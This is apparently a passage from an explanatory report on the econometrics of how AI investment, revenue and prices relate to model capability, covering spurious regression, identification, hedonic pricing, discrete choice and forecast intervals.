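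The policy conclusions differ too. If value is bounded in the terms that matter, restricting a rival's access to chips only delays it, and capable models eventually spread to many developers. If value is unbounded, the restrictions can preserve a lead, and power may concentrate among the few who can afford the most compute. Fogelson and colleagues stress that these are long-run results. Even on a meek measure the gap first widens, so a few years of data may look the same in both cases. A closing gap also doesn't always end the leader's advantage, since even a tiny lead is enough to win a contract that goes to the best model.

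The kind of measure that applies depends on the buyer. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so she has nothing more to gain once the success rate reaches 100 percent. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks at a tolerable error rate, and her gains have no such limit. Annual investment depends on the total that investors expect to earn from both kinds of customer, so its elasticity would change as spending shifted from one kind to the other.

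## Separating capability from everything else that grew

The slope of any fitted curve measures the effect of capability only if nothing else that affects investment changed at the same time. Between 2023 and 2025, more people tried AI, companies built products around it, and investors became keener to fund it. If an analyst regresses investment on test scores alone, the estimated effect of capability includes the effects of all these changes.

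### The slope as a ratio of growth rates

Suppose a region's score and its investment both grow at steady rates, so that their logarithms rise by g and h each year:

log x = a + gt
log w = b + ht.

Solving the first equation for t and substituting it into the second gives

log w = b + (h/g)(log x − a).

The points lie exactly on a line with slope h/g, the ratio of the two growth rates. This is true whether capability drives investment, investment drives capability, or neither affects the other.

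Real growth is less regular, so the fitted slope only comes close to the ratio of the two growth rates. The logarithm of American investment rose by an average of 0.72 a year, and the logarithm of the score rose by 0.18. The ratio of these rates is 3.99, while the least-squares slope is 3.46.

A regression on capability can fit well even when capability has no effect on the outcome. For example, regressing the log balance of a savings account opened in 2023 at five percent interest on the log of the best American MMMU score gives an elasticity of 0.25 and an R² of 0.92, compared with an R² of 0.79 for investment. The same regression for the price of a car that loses a fifth of its value every year gives an elasticity of −1.13 and the same R² as the savings account.

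### Nonsense correlations

Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, and their correlation over the 46 years was 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against such a correlation arising by chance were many millions to one.

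Yule thought that the correlation had no meaning and would disappear over a much longer period, though an enthusiast could argue that the progress of science might have both weakened the church and improved medicine. The usual test assumes that each observation is independent of the one before, but each year's death rate is close to the previous year's. Forty-six such observations therefore contain far less information than 46 independent ones.

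Yule illustrated the problem with two waves of the same length, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. Over a short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 if they move in the same direction and close to −1 if they move in opposite directions. In short samples, values near the true correlation of zero are the least common.

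Granger and Newbold (1974) tested the same idea by simulation in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step, and regressed one on the other. With 50 observations, a test that should find a false relationship 5 percent of the time found one about three quarters of the time. Economists now call such a result a spurious regression. More years of data don't necessarily fix the problem. Johansen (2007) notes in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* that for some series of this kind, the correlation doesn't seem to converge as the sample grows, even if the series are independent.

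With only three observations, random walks are less of a problem. Two unrelated ones pass the 5 percent test about 6 percent of the time, because the test requires a correlation of 0.997 and the series have had little time to wander. Steady growth is a bigger problem. If two unrelated quantities both grow every year, and the standard deviation of their annual log growth is a fifth of its average, three observations will pass the test about half the time.

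Granger and Newbold recommend also running the regression on changes from one observation to the next, which removes much of the shared drift. In their simulations, this reduced the rate of false findings for random walks from 76 to 8 percent. They cite a study of British consumption between 1947 and 1962 in which adjusted R² was 0.99 for the levels and −0.03 for the changes.

Three annual figures give only two changes, so a line through those changes fits exactly. In all three regions, investment grew faster in the year when the score grew more slowly. The slopes are −2.6 for the United States, −6.5 for China and −14.8 for the European Union. Two changes per region are too few to show that better models reduce investment. But the positive slopes in Gui and Dai's original regressions come entirely from both series rising, not from investment rising more when capability rose more.

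Unlike with marriages and deaths, we have good reasons to expect a causal link between investment and capability. The relationship is therefore probably real, but the slope may misstate its size.

### OpenAI's compute and revenue

Three observations can also produce a very precise estimate. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, reports the company's computing capacity alongside its annualized revenue.

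| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualized revenue (billion dollars) | Revenue per gigawatt (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 10.0 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 | 10.0 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 20 | 10.5 |

The post gives the last revenue figure as "$20B+", and the calculations here use 20. With X for the log of compute and W for the log of revenue, the squared deviations of X from its mean sum to 2.535, and the products of the deviations sum to 2.593. The slope is

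2.593 / 2.535 = 1.02.

The squared residuals sum to 0.0004, so the standard error is 0.013. Even with the standard error multiplied by 12.71, the 95% interval runs only from 0.86 to 1.19. R² is 0.9998 and the p-value is 0.008. By the usual standards, this is far better than any of Gui and Dai's regional fits.

Some of the precision comes from lucky rounding. If compute in 2023 was really 0.24 gigawatts, which also rounds to the published 0.2, the slope becomes 1.11 and the interval becomes more than three times as wide, running from 0.55 to 1.67.

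The larger problem is that the interval shows how closely the points follow a line, not why they do. Both quantities roughly tripled every year, so the ratio of their growth rates had to be close to 1. Friar argues that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* reads this as a claim that more AI chips mean more money for the company.

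This may be true, because a company that is short of chips has to turn customers away or limit their use. But the figures would look the same if OpenAI had rented compute in proportion to its sales. A company that always spends the same share of revenue on computing, at constant prices, will show an elasticity of exactly 1, even if extra chips would bring in no extra customers. Regressing compute on revenue gives a slope of 0.98, and the interval is about as narrow.

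Friar describes a loop in which compute leads to better models, better models attract users, users bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. A single slope can't measure each of these links. Friar also has a reason to emphasize the link from compute to revenue, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors were worried about its spending.

### A market that grows by itself

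In the regional regressions, the danger is that θ, the amount buyers would pay for a model at the frontier, rose over the three years. The power law assumes that θ is constant. If it varies from year to year, then

log wₜ = log θₜ + λ log xₜ.

Subtracting one year from another and dividing by the change in log x gives

Δlog w / Δlog x = λ + Δlog θ / Δlog x.

Gui and Dai give this formula and conclude that the expansion of the market between 2023 and 2025 makes their estimates too high, but they don't estimate by how much. With three years instead of two, the last term becomes the least-squares slope of log θ on log x.

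If θ grows at a steady rate, we can calculate the correction from the scores alone. A regression of the year on the log of the American score has a slope of 5.06. The estimate of 3.46 therefore equals λ plus 5.06 times the annual growth in log θ. To bring λ down to the threshold of 2.47, log θ must rise by

(3.46 − 2.47) / 5.06 ≈ 0.195

a year, or about 22 percent. The table shows the λ that remains after allowing for different rates of market growth.

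| Annual growth of θ | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.46 | 3.19 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 2.97 | 2.88 | 1.37 |
| 22% | 2.45 | 2.54 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 1.86 | −0.59 |
| 100% | −0.05 | 0.92 | −2.40 |

If the American market had about doubled each year for reasons unrelated to capability, capability would explain none of its growth. In Europe, unrelated growth of 37 percent a year would have the same effect. The threshold would not change, because the energy exponent comes from comparing regions in a single year. This bias can therefore change a region's label, whereas a change in the scoring scale tends to lower both exponents.

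Distribution is one of several things that could have made the market grow this fast. A model earns more once it is available in office software, through other companies' products and in more countries, even if the model stays the same. Friar describes how OpenAI added subscriptions, workplace plans, usage-based pricing and most recently commerce and advertising, each a new way to earn money from a given level of capability. The company's stated priority for 2026 was to close the gap between what AI can do and how people use it, which implies that revenue could still grow without better models.

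Other causes affect investment without changing what customers would pay. Investors will put more money into a company with the same prospects if capital becomes cheaper or they become more willing to take risks. Rivalry can have a similar effect if each company raises enough money to try to win the whole market. These causes change the relation between investment and willingness to pay rather than θ, but they bias the slope in the same way.

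θ probably grew by at least 22 percent a year, which is not much in a market where OpenAI's revenue was tripling. But some of that growth may be a delayed effect of capability. People who were impressed by a model in 2023 may have needed two years to reorganize their work around it. Subtracting the growth in θ is right for estimating what buyers will pay now for a better model, but it understates the long-run effect of the improvement.

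An analyst could add a time trend to the regression to estimate the growth of θ from the data, but the intercept, slope and trend would then be three parameters for three observations, so the fit is exact. For the United States, it gives λ = −2.6, the same slope as the regression on changes, and a market that more than triples every year. The pooled regression with a separate shift for each year is a better way to remove market growth. It gave an elasticity of about 1.3 with a very wide interval. However, it removes only growth common to all three regions, and American venture capitalists may well have become enthusiastic about AI sooner than European ones.

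### Investment also buys capability

Economists met the problem of two-way causation when they first tried to estimate demand curves from market data. A demand curve shows how much people would buy at each price, and a supply curve shows how much producers would sell. The price and quantity observed in any year lie on both curves. According to Stock and Trebbi's 2003 history of the subject, Philip Wright explained in 1915 that an upward-sloping "demand curve" for pig iron could arise when demand shifted from year to year and the observations traced out the supply curve.

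*What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?* (Working, 1927) explains that whether the fitted line resembles a demand curve or a supply curve depends on which of the two varied more. If harvests vary and tastes don't, the points lie along the demand curve. If both vary, the slope may match neither curve. Misidentifying the curve can reverse the sign of an estimate. The Victorian statistician Robert Giffen reported that the English ate more wheat when its price rose, a finding that *Giffen's Good* (Brunt, 2013) attributes to mistaken identification.

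For AI, one curve describes what capability is worth and the other what money can buy:

log w = log θ + λ log x
log x = log A + β log w.

Here β is the elasticity of capability with respect to investment, and A is the capability that one unit of investment buys, which rises as algorithms and chips improve. Suppose θ and A move independently, and let s be the share of the variance in log x that comes from changes in A. Solving the two equations shows that, in a large sample, the regression of log w on log x has the slope

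sλ + (1 − s)/β.

If only A changes, s is 1 and the slope is λ. If only θ changes, the slope is 1/β, which reflects only the cost of capability, not its value. Suppose λ is 2 and β is 0.2, so that doubling investment raises the score by 15 percent. If changes in A and θ contribute equally to the variance of log x, the slope is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, close to the American estimate, even though the true elasticity, λ = 2, is well below the threshold of 2.47.

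In reality θ and A probably rose together. The slope then still lies between λ and 1/β, but with different weights. Their joint rise is one reason θ and x move together, since a larger market attracts money that pays for better models, so it adds no separate bias on top of the growth in θ. An analyst who knew θ in every year could correct for both at once.

The reverse regression, used earlier to limit the effect of random error in the scores, can also be read as a production relation, with investment as the input and capability as the output. Its slope for the United States, before inversion, is 0.228, so a doubling of investment is associated with a score about 17 percent higher. The data don't favor the earlier reading over this one.

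Algorithmic progress confounds the production reading. Researchers find ways to train a better model with the same computing power, and many of these methods spread to other companies. Scores would therefore have risen even if investment had stayed flat. If better algorithms alone raised the American score by 10 percent a year, the elasticity would fall from 0.228 to 0.10, and doubling investment would raise the score by only 7 percent. If they raised it by 19 percent a year, investment would appear to have no effect.

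Investment pays for part of the algorithmic progress, since companies fund the researchers and the computing for their experiments. Removing all of that progress would therefore attribute too little of the gain to investment. To divide the gain correctly, an analyst would need to know how much of the progress came from the region's own spending and how much from published research or competitors.

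### Which year's score belongs with which year's money

Both readings also require a decision about timing. Money raised in one year may pay for a data center that opens the next year and a model released the year after. Friar writes that OpenAI has to commit to computing capacity years in advance, and that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it. Investors may react to last year's models or try to anticipate next year's.

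Shifting one series by a year leaves two pairs of observations and no degrees of freedom, so the data can't show which timing fits best.

| Investment paired with | Observations | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same year's score | 3 | 3.46 | 3.19 | 1.98 |
| the previous year's score | 2 | 3.50 | 4.94 | 0.53 |
| the next year's score | 2 | 5.50 | 1.38 | 3.26 |

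The American slope hardly changes if investors react a year late. If they instead look a year ahead, China becomes resource-led and the European Union market-led. An analyst could choose the lag from a longer series, but trying several lags and keeping the best fit also uses up information, so the usual interval around the chosen slope would be too narrow.

For quantities that grow steadily, the choice of lag makes almost no difference, because the ratio h/g is the same whichever years we pair. Pairing OpenAI's revenue with the previous year's compute gives an elasticity of 1.10, and pairing it with the next year's gives 0.95. We therefore can't tell from such data whether revenue follows compute or compute follows revenue.

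Even if one series clearly led the other, that wouldn't show which is the cause. If investors correctly foresee that models will soon be much better and buy shares now, investment will rise before capability does, even though the expected capability attracted the money.

### A change in cost that leaves demand alone

To estimate λ, an analyst needs changes in capability that did not come from changes in demand. Philip Wright showed how to use this kind of variation in an appendix to his 1928 book on tariffs for animal and vegetable oils. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) explains that economists generally credit the appendix with introducing instrumental variables. The health policy blog The Incidental Economist quotes Wright's description of two kinds of helpful factor: those that affect demand conditions without affecting cost conditions, and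 those that do the reverse. For costs, he used yield per acre, which depends mostly on the weather. A bad harvest makes a crop scarce without changing buyers' taste for it, so an analyst can estimate the demand curve from how buyers respond.

Let Z be such a cost factor for AI. The estimate is

λ̂ = Cov(Z, log w) / Cov(Z, log x),

the change in willingness to pay that goes with Z, divided by the change in capability that goes with Z. If an unexpected drop in the cost of training raised scores by 5 percent and buyers then paid 10 percent more, λ would be about 2. The growth of the market drops out as long as it is unrelated to Z.

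The method would not work if investment were used as a proxy for willingness to pay. Cheaper training changes how much money a developer needs to raise as well as what its model is worth, so investment could fall even while buyers valued the better model more. Revenue is a safer proxy, although competition can keep prices below what buyers would pay.

Good candidates for Z are scarce. Restrictions on chip exports raise the cost of capability in the affected country, but they may also lead its government to subsidize AI and its companies to prefer domestic models. A published training method lowers costs for everyone, but if it attracts enough attention it also changes what customers and investors expect. An accident that delays a data center is a better candidate because it disrupts supply and is less likely to affect demand directly. This year's demand can't have influenced orders for computing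 capacity placed years earlier, but the two are probably still related because the company placed those orders expecting demand to grow.

A single event would also have to be large. Suppose a chip shortage left one country's models 10 percent less capable. Willingness to pay would fall by 19 percent if λ were 2 and by 27 percent if it were 3. To tell these two values apart, an analyst would have to know within a few percent what revenue would have been without the shortage, in an industry where one leading company's revenue has tripled in a year. Comparing many products or customers, some affected by the shortage and others not, would make this easier, but it would require data on individual models instead of national totals.

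## Estimating the value of capability from prices, usage and individual models

National totals yield one observation a year, but hundreds of models are on sale at published prices, and their capabilities differ widely even within a single month. An analyst could therefore compare models instead of years. Gui and Dai report an early attempt, from a conference discussion of their paper, that fitted model prices over time. This fit reversed the investment-based labels for China and the European Union but not for the United States.

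Gui and Dai give several reasons to distrust this evidence. Companies set prices strategically and charge little at first to win customers. Consumers can often use frontier models for free, and cheaper models sometimes outperform more expensive ones. Slopes from a single year's prices also depend on which models are sampled. They are below the threshold of 2.47 for the most-used models and near it for frontier models.

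If competition grows while models improve, a price-based estimate of λ will be too low. Suppose sellers charge a share m of what a model is worth. A regression of log price on log capability then estimates λ plus the slope of log m on log capability. For the American scores, a steady yearly change in log m shifts the estimate by 5.06 times that change. If m fell by 20 percent each year, the shift would be 5.06 × log 0.8 = −1.13, and a true λ of 3.46 would be estimated as 2.33, which is below the threshold.

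Investment-based estimates are probably too high because the market grew, but λ does not necessarily lie between them and price-based estimates. Gui and Dai's λ describes what the whole market would pay, while a price applies to one unit of use. If a better model also leads people to use AI more, prices alone miss part of the gain.

### What a hedonic regression measures

A hedonic regression relates the prices of products to their qualities. For models on sale over several months, a simple version is

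log p = α + βq + δₜ + e,

where p is the price, q a measure of capability and δₜ a separate constant for each month. The coefficient β shows how much more a better model costs in the same month. The changes in δₜ show how the price of a given level of capability moves over time.

The price gap between two models gives only an upper or lower limit on how much each customer values the improvement. Suppose a basic model costs $1 and a better one $3. Customers who buy the better model value the improvement at $2 or more, and those who stay with the basic one value it at $2 or less. A hospital might have been willing to pay $50, but the prices don't show this. If a competitor then forces the better model's price down to $2, the price gap halves even though nobody values the improvement any less.

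### The falling price of a benchmark score

Newer models often produce far more text before they answer, so a lower price per token doesn't always mean a cheaper answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the cost of running an entire benchmark. They took the number of tokens each model used from Epoch AI and multiplied it by the lowest price on archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models. For GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, they had 138 prices for 93 models between April 2024 and November 2025. With x for the score and t for time in years, they fitted

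log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ log(x/(1 − x)) + β₂t + e.

Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Observations | Yearly fall in price at a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

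These figures come from β₂, so they describe how quickly the price of a fixed score falls. With 13 observations, the software interval is wide enough to include a price increase.

The coefficient more closely related to λ is β₁, which Gundlach and colleagues don't report. We can reconstruct it for GPQA Diamond because they also ran the regression in the other direction, with the score as the outcome. In the same 53 observations, time alone explains 41 percent of the variation in log odds. Time and price together explain 88 percent, and the coefficient on log price is 0.57. The product of the coefficients from the two directions equals the share of the variation left over by time that price explains:

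β₁ × 0.57 = (0.88 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) = 0.80, so β₁ ≈ 1.4.

The coefficient on log odds is in base-10 logarithms of price, the base that reproduces the 5.3-fold yearly fall in price. At the same date, a model scoring 73 costs about 25 times as much as one scoring 50, a difference of one unit of log odds. The elasticity of price with respect to the score is about 6.4 at a score of 50 and 16 at a score of 80.

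These elasticities are high mainly because better answers require larger models or more tokens. Because many providers can offer the same open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), Gundlach and colleagues expect its price to stay close to the cost of the hardware. For such models, β₁ describes the cost of supplying capability, so it is closer in meaning to the energy exponent than to λ.

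Competition also affects the price trend. In mathematics, prices fell 11.7-fold a year for all models but only 4.7-fold for open-weight ones, and Gundlach and colleagues treat such gaps as partly a sign of shrinking profit margins. The trend also varies with capability. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest score band and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

### Pricing a capability index

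*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers much more of the market, with 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Zhu estimates a single capability score for each model from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a method similar to the ECI's, then regresses the log price per token on capability and month. The main comparisons use 496 models. Each regression covers a 13-month window, so the price of capability can change between windows.

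Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given capability fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95% interval from 10 to 59 percent. An index that follows each model's own price fell only 7 percent a year. Sellers rarely changed the price of an existing model, but new models cost about as much as the models they outperformed.

The price gradient, β, is harder to pin down because capability is itself an estimate. Zhu compares three ways of handling its error:

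- Treating the capability estimates as exact gives a median gradient of 1.00 in log price per standard deviation of capability, which means that a model one standard deviation better costs 2.7 times as much.
- Regression calibration moves each estimate toward the average for models that entered the market in the same month. It keeps a share τ²/(τ² + s²) of the gap, where s is the estimate's standard error and τ² is the variance of true capability around that average, here 0.275. A model with the median standard error of 0.135 keeps 94 percent of its gap and one with a standard error of 0.5 keeps 52 percent. The gradient is 0.82.
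- The method chosen in advance draws 20 plausible capability values for each model and combines the results. The gradient is 0.56, which is probably too low because the draws ignore prices and so weaken the link between price and capability.

Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right.

The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. Six of the ten benchmarks that connect older models with newer ones behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six barely changes the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but it cuts the gradient from 1.00 to 0.48 when the estimates are treated as exact. A regression depends on the distances between models as well as their order, so the choice of capability scale still matters even with hundreds of observations.

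Zhu's results also show why estimates from prices over time can differ so much from estimates within a year. Over the 18 months, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations, while their average log price rose by about 0.1. The gradient between the two dates is therefore 0.07, far below the 0.56 that the method chosen in advance gives across models, because buyers received most of the improvement without paying more per token.

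The hedonic gradient also differs from λ in other ways. It relates list prices, before any discounts, to capability measured in standard deviations instead of percentage changes. As Zhu stresses, these prices emerge from the whole market, so they also depend on costs, subsidies and strategy.

### Using customers' choices

To estimate willingness to pay, an analyst needs to know what customers chose as well as what the choices cost. Discrete-choice models use market shares for this. They assume that each customer picks the option with the highest value to them, and that this value depends on capability, price, other qualities and personal taste. In the simplest version, the shares of two models, A and B, satisfy

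log(s_A/s_B) = γ log(x_A/x_B) − a log(p_A/p_B) + ξ_A − ξ_B.

Here γ measures how strongly capability attracts customers, a measures how strongly price deters them, and ξ stands for qualities the analyst can't observe, such as reliability or brand. If capability rises one percent and the price rises γ/a percent, the shares stay the same, so γ/a is the elasticity of willingness to pay for a given amount of use.

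Suppose A scores 80 and costs $10, B scores 70 and costs $5, and they have no other differences. A hedonic comparison gives an elasticity of log 2/log(80/70) = 5.2. But suppose A also sells 1.5 times as much as B, so customers must value its advantage at more than $5. To find out how much more, the analyst needs a price change. If A cuts its price by 10 percent and its sales rise to 1.7 times B's, then

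a = log(1.7/1.5) / log(1/0.9) = 1.19.

At that sensitivity, A would have to charge about $14.07 to sell only as much as B. The elasticity of willingness to pay is then log(14.07/5)/log(80/70) = 7.7. Gui and Dai suggest that future work use a version of this comparison that measures how price varies with capability among models with equal market shares. They also suggest full discrete-choice estimation once prices depend less on investor subsidies.

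Price sensitivity is the hardest part to estimate. Gundlach and colleagues found only one proprietary model in their data that changed its token prices, so most of the variation comes from comparing different models. Unobserved qualities then bias the estimate. If model A is also faster, its seller can charge more and still sell more, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. In the example, halving *a* would raise the estimated elasticity from 7.7 to 10.3. An unexpected change in one seller's costs would help, because it can move the price without changing the model.

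Usage data for such work exist. Zhu, Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng (2025) studied the market for AI models using data from Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. They found that models of comparable capability differ widely in price. This suggests that buyers care about more than benchmark scores, or that many don't compare prices closely. An analyst would have to separate these explanations before interpreting γ/a as the value of capability.

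Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) is a descriptive study of substitution between models, market expansion and multihoming, where a customer uses several models. The last two complicate the simple formula. A company might use a cheap model for routine requests and an expensive one for difficult requests, so its choices don't show that one model is better value overall. And if a new model attracts people who previously used no AI, its share among existing models understates its effect on total willingness to pay. The analyst then has to include the option of buying nothing, which requires estimating the number of potential customers.

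Weighting by usage can also change the results of a hedonic study considerably. For 56 models with usage records for 2025, Zhu finds that prices at constant capability fell by 86 percent a year (1.94 in logs) if every model counts equally and by 95 percent (3.07 in logs) if models are weighted by token use. The sample covers only one marketplace, so it may not represent companies that buy directly from developers.

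### What 809 models reveal about the cost side

Data on individual models are more informative about how developers produce capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their outcome is the log odds of the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, and they fitted

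log odds = β₀ + β_c log(training compute) + period effect + company effect + e.

The period effect captures technical progress shared by all developers, and the company effect captures a developer's own methods, the "secret sauce" of the title. With both held constant, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log odds. A national dataset with three observations is too small for such controls.

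Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to measure how much each factor matters. It adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Training compute accounts for 32 percent of the variation across all models and 45 percent among major developers. Depending on the sample, shared progress accounts for 3 to 10 percent, company effects for 14 to 34 percent, and differences between individual models for the remaining 32 to 47 percent.

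Compute matters more at the frontier. In a separate calculation, Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of the best model's performance to compute in the first period and 88 percent in the last. Frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between those periods, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress. Since much of the investment pays for compute, this makes it more likely that the national plots of investment against the best score partly reflect the cost of capability.

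The coefficient also allows a check on the energy exponent. Converting 0.79 to natural logarithms gives 0.343, so the elasticity of compute with respect to the score is

1 / (0.343 × (1 − x)),

or about 5.8 at a score of 50 and 14.6 at a score of 80. Gui and Dai's constant exponent of 2.47 isn't directly comparable, because it comes from a different test and from data-center electricity instead of training compute. Still, an energy exponent that rises this steeply would make it much easier for costs to overtake value near the frontier.

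The regression doesn't establish cause and effect either. If developers reserve their best methods for their largest training runs, the coefficient includes some of the benefit of those methods as well as the effect of compute. The regression also can't estimate λ, however many models it includes, because it contains no prices or sales.

### Substituting compute for researchers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates a different elasticity, also from a small sample, that has influenced debates about whether AI could rapidly improve itself. This elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily AI laboratories can replace researchers with computing power, or the reverse. It is the percentage rise in the ratio of compute to staff when wages rise one percent relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, many additional AI researchers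 could speed up progress even with a fixed supply of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage of compute would increasingly hold them back.

The data cover OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, at most 25 combinations of company and year. Assuming that each laboratory minimizes its costs, the regression is

log(compute/staff) = company effect + σ log(wage/price of compute) + e.

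This gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and researchers appear to be good substitutes. But researchers may need to test their ideas on models close to the frontier, and the compute needed for one such test has grown greatly. An alternative version therefore replaces compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory could run, and uses the cost of one experiment as the price. The same data then give a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in theory, but an estimate this close to zero suggests that experiments and researchers are strong complements.

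The standard errors are 0.34 and 0.18, or 0.66 and 0.42 after allowing for guesswork in the data. With only four companies, a cautious analyst would multiply these by 3.18 instead of 1.96 to get 95% intervals. With the larger errors, those intervals run from 0.5 to 4.7 and from −1.4 to 1.2, and both include 1, the boundary between substitutes and complements.

Critics have questioned the estimates of research compute, which come from training compute scaled by a single ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This method implies that OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million, although the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. An undercount doesn't bias σ if its size is unrelated to relative prices, just as an index that always misses half of all investment leaves λ unchanged. But the undercount may well have changed as the laboratories grew and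 compute became cheaper.

Another objection is that laboratories may not minimize costs at market prices. Hiring quickly is expensive, cloud partners may supply compute on special terms, and staff receive much of their pay in shares. Whitfill and Wu accept that their model might be wrong here and suggest controlling for past staffing. They lean toward the version of the model with frontier experiments but say the evidence should shift beliefs only modestly.

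Later work can easily lose this caution. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) keeps it, citing the study only for the possibility that experimental compute strongly complements researchers and could slow AI progress. But if a forecaster used the study's estimate of −0.10 and ignored the 2.58, that choice of specification would determine the forecast's conclusion.

### The estimators compared

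The table compares these approaches with the original regression. Only the first two estimate λ with data now in use, and both rely on a proxy for willingness to pay.

| Estimator | Quantity it identifies | Observations | Main assumption | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment over time (Gui and Dai) | λ, if investment tracks willingness to pay | 3 per region | Market size stays constant | Too high if the market grows by itself |
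| Model prices over time (Gui and Dai's comparison) | λ, if prices track willingness to pay | Not reported | Sellers capture a constant share of value | Too low if competition increases |
| Benchmark cost (Gundlach and colleagues) | Price trend at a given score | 13 to 53 in the main samples | One trend applies at every score | Mixes technical progress with changing profit margins |
| Hedonic price index (Zhu) | Price gradient and price trend at a given capability | 496 models over 19 months | The index spaces models correctly | Unreliable benchmarks distort the gradient |
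| Discrete choice | Willingness to pay for a given amount of use | Many models, with prices and market shares | Price changes are unrelated to unobserved quality | Too high if customers look less price-sensitive than they are |
| Performance decomposition (Mertens and colleagues) | Effect of training compute on the score | 809 models | Compute is unrelated to unobserved methods | Too high if the largest models also use the best methods |
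| Compute and staff (Whitfill and Wu) | Elasticity of substitution in AI research | At most 25 company-years | Laboratories minimize costs at market prices | Direction unclear, because much of the data is estimated |

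## Using the estimate in a forecast

A dollar forecast from Gui and Dai's fit to U.S. data requires only a future MMMU score. At a score of 95, the fitted line gives 371 × 0.95^3.46, or about $311 billion of private investment.

### A prediction interval

The confidence interval for λ covers only the slope. A forecaster needs a prediction interval, which allows for the uncertainty of the whole line and for the scatter of single years around it. With X₀ for the logarithm of the future score, the standard error of the prediction is

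s √(1 + 1/n + (X₀ − X̄)² / Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)²).

For a score of 95, this is 0.479 × √(1 + 0.333 + 0.920) = 0.719. Multiplying by 12.71, as for the slope, gives 9.14. Because this is on a log scale, the 95% interval extends by a factor of e^9.14, or about 9,300, above and below the forecast, from $33 million to $2,900 trillion.

Of the three terms under the root, the 1 represents the scatter of a single year and contributes 44 percent of the variance. The second term contributes 15 percent and reflects uncertainty about the height of the line at the average score. The third contributes 41 percent and reflects uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further the score is from the average. More years of data would shrink the last two terms but not the first, because investment in any one year would still depend on things like the timing of a few large financing rounds.

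Dropping the first term gives an interval for typical investment at a score of 95, which is the right one for someone planning over many years. It still extends by a factor of about 910 each way, because we hardly know how noisy the data are. If we knew that the noise level was exactly 0.479, the interval for a single year would run from $76 billion to about $1.3 trillion, a factor of 4.1 each way. When the noise level is estimated from the data, the 50% interval for a single year runs from $151 billion to $638 billion. This interval is probably more useful to report, because it depends much less on rare samples.

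The central figure of $311 billion is a median, since it comes from converting a logarithm back into dollars. The average outcome is higher, because errors above the median are larger in dollars than those below it. If the noise level were known, the average would be about $403 billion. Here the noise is estimated from one degree of freedom, which makes the average infinite, so this fit can't provide an "expected" investment figure for budgeting.

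These calculations assume the future score is known. Uncertainty about the score adds little to the uncertainty of the forecast, since the line gives $258 billion at a score of 90 and $371 billion at 100. Market growth for other reasons could add much more uncertainty, which the interval doesn't include.

### Checking the curve against 2026

A like-for-like test is not yet possible because there is no full-year figure for private investment in 2026. Oddly, the curve predicts that American investment will fall in 2026 unless the best score reaches about 92.7, because the 2025 level was well above its estimate. At a score of 88, the curve predicts $239 billion, compared with $286 billion in 2025.

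A forecaster could instead start from the 2025 figure and use only the slope. Investment then rises by a factor of (88/85.4)^3.46 = 1.11, to $317 billion. The first method treats the high figure for 2025 as a temporary deviation, and the second treats it as permanent. Three observations are too few to tell which is right, and the choice changes the forecast by a third.

Even under the second method, investment would be only 73 percent above its 2025 level if the score rose to 100. Revenue has already grown far more. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026). For a power law in the MMMU score to explain this 3.5-fold rise, λ would have to be at least 7.9, even if the best model now answered every question correctly. This doesn't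 refute the fit to investment, because revenue is a different measure, but it does show that a forecaster can't use λ = 3.46 with a constant market size to predict what customers will pay.

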